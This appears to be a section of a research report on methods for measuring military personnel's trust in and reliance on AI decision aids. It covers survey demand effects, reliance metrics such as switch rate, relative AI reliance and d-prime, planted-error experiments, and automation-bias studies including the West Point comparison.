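Personal contact is the first obstacle to applying Mummolo and Peterson's null result to field trials. They point out that earlier theorists considered automated surveys the least likely setting for demand effects, because participants never meet the researcher. In a field trial, soldiers may spend a week with the test team and the company's engineers. Many online respondents also could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it, and the blog post *Hey, Participants in Survey Experiments Aren't Paying Attention* (2019) raises the possibility that inattention explains the null result.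 Soldiers are more likely to notice what a commander says at a briefing. They may also have more reason to act on it, since an officer who disappoints a superior may have to work for that person for another two years, while an online participant who disappoints a researcher loses at most a small payment.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand effects change the difference between two experimental groups. If official enthusiasm adds half a point to every soldier's rating, the difference between an old display and a new one stays the same, so their test would not detect the bias. The bias would still distort a calibration study, which compares the level of trust with the system's actual performance. If soldiers privately and correctly expect a robot to succeed 80 per cent of the time, but write 90 because their commander championed it, the study would report overtrust that does not exist.

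### Why the bias can run in either direction

Adoption pressure probably raises reported trust. An officer who has heard for a year that AI is a teammate has little reason to volunteer that it performs poorly. Professional pride can lower reported trust. A pilot with 2,000 flight hours may not want to admit to depending on an automated aid, and a planner may hesitate to praise software that could justify a smaller staff. Resentment can also lower it. BGR reports that launching GenAI.mil without training or technical guidance added to service members' unease. Mummolo and Peterson note that earlier researchers had identified "negativistic" participants, who do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants.

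The effect of fear of blame on reported trust is harder to predict. After approving a bad plan, an officer may claim to have doubted the program all along, or may stress how much everyone trusted it so that the software seems to be at fault. Official messages also conflict. Lopez mentions that GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it produces. A soldier who wants to look compliant might therefore agree strongly with "I use the system every day" and disagree with "I accept its answers without checking".

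These pressures may cancel out in the average but still distort the correlation between trust and use. Suppose candid trust ratings would have a standard deviation of 1, but half the officers add a point to please the commander and half subtract one out of pride, regardless of how much they actually trust or use the system. The average stays the same, but a true correlation of 0.45 would be measured as about 0.32. Pressure can also inflate the correlation if the officers who feel it most both report more trust and use the system more. Because the direction of the bias is uncertain, researchers cannot correct for demand effects by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

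### Remedies and their costs

Anonymity is the most direct protection against superiors who might read the answers. Its main drawback is that researchers can't match each person's trust ratings to their behaviour, so they can't test whether the ratings predict it. Using code numbers instead of names solves this problem, as long as soldiers believe that nobody in their chain of command can decode them. *Application of a New Method for Linking Anonymous Survey Data* (2010) tested a way to link soldiers' anonymous health surveys over time, using 4,903 surveys completed three months after deployment, 3,110 at six months and 2,544 at twelve. In small trials, people may be identifiable even without their names. For example, rank and flight hours could be enough to identify someone in a group of 17 aviators.

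Anonymous forms may also be easier to fill in carelessly. Wong and Gerras argue that officers find it easier to give a false answer by ticking a box than by speaking to someone in person. In their own discussions, officers usually began by denying that they had ever filed a false report, and hints to the contrary took about 20 minutes to emerge. Long interviews by people outside the chain of command may therefore bring out doubts that a form would miss. Wong and Gerras were outside the chain of command, but both worked at the Army War College and had served as Army officers. Researchers with fewer ties to the Army may seem safer to talk to, but they need clearances and time to learn the work, and they still depend on commanders for access.

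A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researchers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes it among the methods for studying sensitive attitudes. Half the soldiers see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I would not rely on this system in combat". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30 per cent of soldiers agree with the sensitive one.

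A list experiment gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. If the counts had a standard deviation of 1 and the study had 114 soldiers, as many as the Picatinny team drew on for its trust measures, the estimate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 37 percentage points, compared with about 8 for a direct question. The method is therefore more practical for a survey of thousands of GenAI.mil users than for a weapons trial. It also produces no score for any individual, so it cannot show whether the soldiers who distrust a system are the ones who ignore it.

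Neutral framing requires far fewer resources. Researchers can describe the system without praise, say that criticism is as useful as approval, and keep the vendor's staff out of the room, but they can't make soldiers forget official promotion they have already seen, such as posters in the corridor. Removing official enthusiasm from a study isn't always desirable either. Such enthusiasm distorts soldiers' answers about their private beliefs, but it is also part of the conditions in which they will use the system under orders, so a study that aims to predict that use may need to keep it.

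Researchers can also estimate how large the bias could be. De Quidt and colleagues tell one group that the researchers expect high ratings and another that they expect low ones. The candid average should lie between the two results. Suppose an old display scores 4.4 with the low cue and 4.7 with the high one, and a new display scores 5.0 and 5.3. The smallest possible improvement is 5.0 minus 4.7, or 0.3 points, and the largest is 5.3 minus 4.4, or 0.9. The new display therefore scores higher even in the worst case, but the study needs four groups, one for each combination of display and cue.

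The method assumes that participants tend to comply with a cue rather than defy it, and that the cue is stronger than any pressure they already feel. De Quidt and colleagues found good support for the first assumption among their online participants. The second is doubtful in an armed force, where a sentence in a researcher's instructions has to compete with an order from the Secretary of War. If soldiers have already raised their ratings to satisfy that order, the candid average may be lower than both groups' averages. A commander could deliver a stronger cue, but would have to tell some soldiers to expect a bad system and might then struggle to persuade them to use it.

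## Behavioural measures: agreement, switching and appropriate reliance

Researchers can record what soldiers do with a machine's advice instead of asking how much they trust the machine. A decision, unlike an attitude, can be right or wrong, so researchers can score it against ground truth. The score depends on when participants see the advice and on which decisions the researchers count. Demand effects can still influence behaviour, since an officer may accept more advice than usual while a commander is watching.

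### Advice at once or after a first answer

In a concurrent protocol, participants see the case and the machine's advice together. In a sequential protocol, they first answer alone, then see the advice and may change their answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists two further options, advice on demand and advice after a delay.

The first answer lets researchers distinguish cases where the aid may have influenced a participant from those where the two already agreed. Suppose an officer and an identification aid both label a vehicle hostile. In a concurrent study, researchers cannot tell whether the officer followed the aid or would have said "hostile" anyway. In a sequential study, they can exclude cases where the officer's first answer matched the aid's and examine those where it differed.

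However, asking for a first answer can change reliance. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output with the image, and the other had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. They also rated the advice as less useful. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people reading AI summaries of customer reviews. When the summary came after the reviews, readers often did not change their opinion.

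Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may reduce over-reliance, but *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) warns that it may also increase under-reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, acknowledge that this sequential protocol changes the task, and call their own sequential measures an approximation of real behaviour. They suggest predicting first answers with a model built from the answers of people who worked without AI. This would leave the task unchanged, but the prediction could be wrong for any particular person. Some military software, such as a planning program, shows its recommendation immediately, so a sequential study could underestimate how often officers will follow it in normal use.

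Agreement is harder to interpret when participants choose whether to see the AI's advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was correct on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. When participants had to request the advice, they did so in about 27 per cent of trials. They agreed with requested advice more often than with advice that appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. People may ask for advice mainly when they are unsure, so the higher agreement does not show that requesting advice makes them more willing to follow it.

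### Agreement rate, switch rate and weight of advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's overestimation of their own competence affects reliance, gives formulas for the two most basic measures:

Agreement rate = final decisions that match the machine's advice ÷ all decisions

Switch rate = changes to the machine's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

The agreement rate requires neither a first answer nor ground truth, so a test team can calculate it from almost any log. But it can be high even if the machine has no influence. In the X-ray study, only about 7 per cent of the possible findings were present. Two people who each marked 7 per cent of the findings at random would agree on 87 per cent of them, because both would usually mark "absent".

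The switch rate excludes these coincidences, but researchers define it inconsistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the measures in this field, describes it as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If an officer makes 100 decisions, disagrees with the machine on 40 and switches on 26 of those, the switch rate is 26 per cent by that description and 65 per cent by the formula above. Switch rates from two studies are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same denominator.

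When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer expects an enemy column to arrive in 10 hours, the program predicts 6, and the officer settles on 8. The weight of advice is (8 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to drop the case.

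An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every officer moved halfway towards the advice, or that half adopted it and the rest ignored it. The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the first estimate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, notes that people often discount advice far from their own judgement, although clinicians in one earlier study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. A program with better forecasts could therefore receive less weight than its rival because its forecasts were further from people's first estimates.

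### Compliance and reliance in alarm research

Research on alarms uses "compliance" and "reliance" in a narrower sense. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review led by the US Army Research Laboratory, defines compliance as responding to an alarm and taking the action it calls for, and reliance as accepting the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. For example, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* concerns software that highlights areas where operators are likely to find undersea threats. In these terms, an operator complies with the software by investigating each highlighted area and relies on it by skipping the other areas.

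Alarm researchers measure compliance and reliance separately because different errors affect them. Drnec and colleagues explain that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed threats make people monitor the system more closely and so reduce reliance. A single agreement rate would combine the two effects.

Neither rate shows whether the operator behaved well unless the system's error rates are also known. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, and that this produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 radar contacts are hostile, and a system flags 18 of those 20 along with 49 harmless contacts. Only 27 per cent of its alarms are real, but 99.8 per cent of the contacts it does not flag are harmless. An operator who checks each alarm before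 acting will have a lower compliance rate than one who acts immediately, and will probably make better decisions.

The effect of false alarms also varies between studies. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability. Some earlier driving studies found that more false alarms reduced compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

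### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

People can have identical agreement and switch rates even when their judgement differs greatly. Suppose three officers each make 100 yes-or-no identifications with help from the same AI. Each officer is right in 60 cases before seeing the advice, and the AI is right in 80. Officer A accepts all the advice, while officers B and C accept some of it.

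| First answer and advice | Cases | A switches | B switches | C switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are only two possible answers, so when an officer and the AI are both wrong, they have given the same answer. Each officer therefore starts with 60 agreements and 40 disagreements. If nobody changes an answer that matches the AI's, B and C both switch in 26 of the 40 disagreements, or 65 per cent, and both finish with an agreement rate of 86 per cent. But B finishes with 82 right answers and C with 74.

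Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that distinguish such officers:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Officer B scores 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8 on relative AI reliance and 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 on relative self-reliance. Officer C scores 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 and 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, so C's main weakness is abandoning right answers.

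Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Accepting all of the AI's advice would give 80 right answers. B gains 8 by rejecting wrong advice and loses 6 by rejecting right advice, for a total of 82. C gains 4 and loses 10, for a total of 74. By this standard B's reliance is appropriate and C's is not, although C does better with the AI than without it.

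Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI classified half of them correctly. Participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 29.6 per cent on relative AI reliance and 71.9 per cent on relative self-reliance. The researchers took the second figure as evidence that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

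Participants kept 71.9 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they abandoned 28.1 per cent. They switched to right advice at almost the same rate, 29.6 per cent. They seem to have kept their first answer about seven times in ten, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Its relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9 per cent (p = .05), while its relative self-reliance, 69.5 per cent, was not significantly different. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after the advice in this group and fell by 1.6 points in the first, a significant difference (p = .02). This is reasonable evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Simply accepting more advice would not have raised accuracy, because half the advice was wrong.

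Both ratios can rest on very few cases. In this experiment, participants reviewed 16 cases and were right a little over half the time, so each person's ratio depended on roughly four decisions. In the example of 100 identifications, the relative self-reliance scores of B and C come from ten cases each. If the two officers were equally good at resisting wrong advice, a gap as large as 8 versus 4 would arise by chance about one time in six.

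The ratios also compare people on different cases. An expert's first answers may be wrong only on the hardest identifications, where it is also hardest to see that the AI is right. A novice also gets easier cases wrong and may correct those errors more readily. The novice could score higher on relative AI reliance without being a better judge of advice. Giving everyone the same cases does not solve this, because each person's errors determine which cases count towards the ratios.

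### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

Someone might accept right advice because they can tell it from wrong advice, or because they are ready to accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons by comparing a hit rate with a false-acceptance rate. The hit rate is relative AI reliance, the rate at which the person switches to right advice. The false-acceptance rate, at which they switch to wrong advice, is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

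The standard measure of discernment is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Officer B, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, has a d′ of about 1.7. Officer C, with rates of 0.67 and 0.6, has a d′ of about 0.2, which is close to zero, the value for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. An officer who accepted advice at random in 65 per cent of disagreements would get 73 answers right on average, only one fewer than C.

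A separate score, the criterion, measures readiness to accept advice. It is minus half the sum of the two z values, and a negative value means the person leans towards accepting. B scores 0, leaning neither way, and C scores about −0.3. These formulas assume that a person's impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal distributions with the same spread. Few reliance studies have enough decisions per person to check this assumption.

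A simpler check is to add the two ratios. For anyone who switches at random, at whatever rate, the sum will be 1 on average. B's sum is 1.6 and C's is 1.07. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests ways to improve reliance on language models, instead divides the hit rate by the false-acceptance rate, so chance is again 1. B scores 4 and C about 1.1.

Looking at only one ratio can make a change in people's willingness to accept advice look like better judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only showed which features mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice.

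### Comparing decisions with the best achievable result

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each kind of error reduces performance. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which in a sequential study is the switch rate. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly, but can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's.

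In the example, the baseline is the better of the officer alone (60) and the AI alone (80), so it is 80. The ceiling is 90 if the information in each case is enough to show who is right, because the officer and the AI give the same wrong answer in the remaining 10 cases. Good judgement can therefore add at most 10 right answers to the baseline.

The ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75 per cent. B and C accept it in only 65 per cent, so both under-rely by this definition, even though C also accepts 6 of 10 wrong answers. If someone with perfect discernment were limited to 26 switches, all 26 would be to right advice, and the score would be 86. Guo and colleagues use this intermediate score to divide the officer's shortfall into two parts:

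Reliance loss = (ceiling − best score at the officer's reliance level) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (best score at that level − officer's score) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

Both officers have a reliance loss of (90 − 86) ÷ 10 = 0.4. B's discrimination loss is (86 − 82) ÷ 10 = 0.4, while C's is (86 − 74) ÷ 10 = 1.2. Because C's discrimination loss is larger than C's reliance loss, C needs help recognising which advice is good more than encouragement to accept more of it.

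Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants accepted too much advice, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and accepting advice in the wrong cases reduced it far more. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting them as well. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing people improving on the AI.

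In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. They saw the AI's advice either with the case (concurrent) or after giving a first answer (sequential). Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning their overall use of the AI was closer to the best level, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, meaning they were slightly worse at telling when it was wrong.

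The framework's weak point is the ceiling, which depends on what an ideal decision-maker could have learned from each case. Researchers cannot observe this directly when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker could have inferred the recorded outcomes, which sets the ceiling too high. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

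The choice of ceiling can reverse the assessment of an officer. If nothing in the 40 disagreements indicates which answer is right, the best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time, because it is right in 30 of them. The ceiling then falls to 80, the same as the baseline, and officer A, who accepts everything, is following the best policy.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, selected from 729 search results. They found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies scored every decision for over-reliance and under-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was, which the review calls the traditional view. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view and assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

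The same behaviour can receive different labels and scores under each view. Dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one is appropriate reliance under the traditional view, correct AI reliance under the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Officer B finishes with the AI's wrong answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, so the traditional over-reliance rate is 60 per cent. Under the appropriateness view, the rate is 20 per cent (2 of 10), because the 10 cases in which B was already wrong do not count.

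Schemmer and colleagues reasonably leave these cases out, because an AI that repeats a person's mistake has not misled anyone. But a commander who wants the officer to act as a safeguard also needs to know about shared errors, because they go into the order unnoticed. Military studies should report both figures.

The evidence in the review is also far from military practice. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used simulated AI. Twenty used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one (some used both), so most of the evidence comes from a procedure that may itself reduce reliance. Most studies used classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which planning and drafting often lack.

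Even so, the review probably makes the field look more rigorous than it is. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their figures do not show how many researchers still use those measures alone.

### Blind acceptance and right outcomes

A common objection to behavioural measures is that a person can reach the right answer by accepting advice blindly. Officer A does this in 80 cases out of 100 and is right more often than Officer C, who at least rejects some of the advice. A headquarters that ranked its officers by accuracy would therefore prefer A.

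The objection holds for accuracy, and it can also apply to composite scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the study offers no evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, people who simply accept it more often can raise such a score without judging it any better.

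The objection is much weaker against the pair of ratios. Officer A scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, which shows the habit of always following the AI's advice. This works only if the test includes enough wrong advice, so some researchers plant errors.

Blind acceptance may not always be a fault. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person could expect the AI to do better. In its example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. An uncertain person should accept the AI's answer, and that choice is still reasonable if the answer turns out to be a rare error. Fok and Weld recommend grading the strategy.

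This is fairer to the person making the decision, but it depends on knowing how accurate the AI is under current conditions. In war, an enemy may try to deceive the AI. If its accuracy fell as a result, accepting all its advice would still look reasonable based on its past record. A military evaluation therefore needs to establish whether officers can recognise bad advice, even if accepting all of it gives the best average result in the test.

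Records of what people check can help measure reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged whether participants opened the links supplied with a language model's answer or searched the web themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured fact-checking alongside accuracy and agreement, and compared all three when a chatbot was right and when it was wrong. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be a log showing whether the staff officer opened the fuel table before approving the river crossing. Such a log would be imperfect evidence, because an officer may open the table without understanding it, or may know the figures well enough not to need it.

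## Experiments that plant errors in the machine's advice

Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the machine's advice is wrong, and a good system is seldom wrong. If an aid for identifying vehicles errs in one case in 50, an officer who reviews 50 cases will see one error on average, and more than a third of officers will see none. Researchers therefore plant errors in the machine's output and record who catches them. Because they planted the errors, they know in advance which advice is wrong.

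### How a planted-error study works

Researchers first choose which faults to plant, ideally from the system's own record of failures. A planning program might apply road fuel consumption to cross-country movement, leave out a bridge's weight limit, or place an enemy unit where it was yesterday. Researchers write these faults into otherwise sound recommendations, changing one thing at a time so that they know exactly what an officer has to find.

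Experts who will not take part then check the material. They confirm that each planted fault is in fact wrong, that an officer could find it with the maps, tables and time available, and that the rest of the advice is sound. If the experts miss an unplanned error, an officer who spots it will count as having rejected good advice.

Each faulty recommendation needs a correct version of the same item. At item 9, half the officers might see the program recommend a convoy route over a bridge too weak to carry it, while the other half see a correct route. At item 17, the groups swap. Without this swap, a low catch rate could simply mean that the faulty items were harder. The two versions must also match in layout, length and tone, because a typing error or a missing grid reference would reveal the faulty one.

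During the session, researchers record detection and correction separately. One officer may look up the bridge's weight limit, mention a doubt to a colleague and send the plan anyway. Another may reject the crossing for fear of artillery, without noticing that the bridge is weak. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they ask the officers for their reasons. They also count challenges to sound advice, since an officer who challenges everything will catch every planted error. Researchers need both counts to calculate the ratios and d′.

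A comparison group does the same task without the machine. If a third of these planners also choose the weak bridge, the advice did not cause all the mistakes among the officers who had it. Afterwards, the researchers tell participants which errors were planted, ask when they became suspicious, and correct anything false they may have learned.

### Choosing the errors

People miss more faults when faults are rare. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was constantly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. But rare faults take a long time to study. If one recommendation in fifty is faulty, an officer has to read 150 to see three faults, which takes five hours at two minutes each. If one in two is faulty, the officer needs to read only six, which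 takes 12 minutes. Most experiments use far higher error rates than anyone would tolerate in a fielded system, so they probably overstate how many errors officers would catch in service.

The severity of an error is easy to confuse with how easy it is to spot. A plan that routes a brigade into the sea contains a severe error that is easy to spot, while a fuel estimate that is 5 per cent too low is a minor error that is hard to spot. If all the severe errors in a study are also obvious, a high catch rate for them is weak evidence that officers check harder when more is at stake. Researchers can avoid this problem by including severe errors that are hard to spot and minor ones that are easy to spot.

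If nobody could find a planted error, researchers can measure only participants' willingness to accept advice. They also can't distinguish one display or officer from another if everyone finds the error. In some tasks, advice of any kind makes little difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed participants simulated battlefield scenes with or without software that labels people and objects on a screen. The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices in simple scenes, where they were confident in what they saw. Participants might catch most wrong labels planted in such scenes but miss more of them in smoke or at night. A pilot test with unaided participants helps researchers find errors of moderate difficulty.

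False statements are easier to plant than omissions because a wrong label is on the screen for the officer to question. To catch an omission, the officer has to search where the machine reported nothing, so the study must allow time for that search and a way to act on what they find. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission because participants who received no advice in a round had no second chance to answer. Omissions can also be systematic. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave soldiers a detector that was more likely to find one kind of target than another. A soldier who knows only such a detector's overall miss rate does not know which targets it is more likely to miss.

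Researchers should analyze the first error separately. An officer who has caught one error reads the program's next recommendation more suspiciously, so a catch rate averaged over three errors combines responses from before and after that change. The first error is the relevant one for a headquarters that has used a program for months without trouble. An officer who misses it and gets no feedback may be no more alert afterwards, so researchers should separate the first error shown from the first error noticed. They also need to vary when the first error appears, because if it always comes in the fourth hour, they cannot tell whether officers missed it because they trusted the program or because they were tired.

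### Combat-identification experiments

Much of the early military work concerned friendly fire. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes devices that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target and identify the target as a friend if the signal comes back. Participants had either no aid or one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time, so that researchers could measure over-reliance and under-reliance together.

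In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and reported whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

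That result is a good reason to analyse first failures separately, since the errors used to measure the students' reliance also changed it. It also complicates the usual advice to tell users about a system's weaknesses, because explaining why an aid errs can lead them to excuse its errors.

Telling people how often an aid errs may work better. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that recognises friends by their transponders and reports everyone else as "unknown". An unknown target may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed. In a simulation, 24 participants worked with and without the aid at different levels of reliability, and half of them knew the level. The researchers measured reliance by how much the aid changed a participant's general readiness to call a target hostile. Those who knew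 the reliability adjusted this readiness more appropriately. Knowing the reliability helps an officer decide how to treat "unknown" targets in general, but the officer still cannot tell which of them is a friend with a broken transponder.

Few of these experiments used soldiers in realistic conditions. An exception is *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, in which 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds from rifles fitted with an identification system that was right 100 or 60 per cent of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. This was much closer to combat than viewing slides, but a sample of 12 can detect only large effects.

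Later experiments moved from spotting targets to judging plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. In every block of eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong three times because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent. This fault is realistic because planning software often lacks information that the staff has. Participants chose better when the agent showed more of its reasoning, and they took no longer to respond. However, the agent was wrong often enough to give them good reason to read its reasoning closely, and the experiment does not show whether they would keep doing so after a long run of sound plans.

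Another U.S. Army experiment found less benefit from explanations, but it measured opinions instead of decisions. In *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, participants watched soldier-robot teams on a course and rated the robots. The robot occasionally misinterpreted an event and acted wrongly. Participants' ratings depended on its reliability, regardless of how much of its reasoning it displayed. Explanations may therefore help people decide when to overrule a machine without improving their opinion of it.

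### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest planted-error experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look.

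After each first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their mind. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice. A typical participant received about nine recommendations, about half of them wrong.

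Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, switching depended on their knowledge of and experience with AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. In their interpretation, beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts find a balance.

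The switch rate alone cannot establish this, since people in the middle may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad. In a supplementary analysis of participants who did poorly during practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at choosing when to follow it, at least if they are weak at the task.

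Most participants were weak at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses very little by accepting a recommendation, so calling that acceptance over-reliance overrates the person's own judgement. The random errors also meant that the advice was right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance, so participants lost nothing on average by ignoring it.

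### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for over-reliance in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). But these totals include rounds in which the AI was right and over-reliance was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues considered only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets were still about half as likely as civilians to accept a wrong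 identification, but their estimated rate was about twice the 3.9 per cent calculated from all rounds.

The study's figures for under-reliance are also doubtful, given the number of rounds analysed. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad. They say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four ninths of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds, close to the 516 they analysed. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

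If so, the advice was correct in about 258 rounds, and the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89 per cent. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so in most of these 229 rounds they probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The coding appears to count such agreement as rejection. Relative AI reliance would avoid this problem because it counts only cases where the person's first answer was wrong.

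Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why cadets accepted wrong advice less often. Skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, close to guessing, while the cadets could usually see for themselves that the AI was wrong. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Timing may also have contributed, because the civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made wrong answers from AI a common experience.

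The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) as when it was described as still in training (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the "untested" one, so believing the label did not help them identify bad advice.

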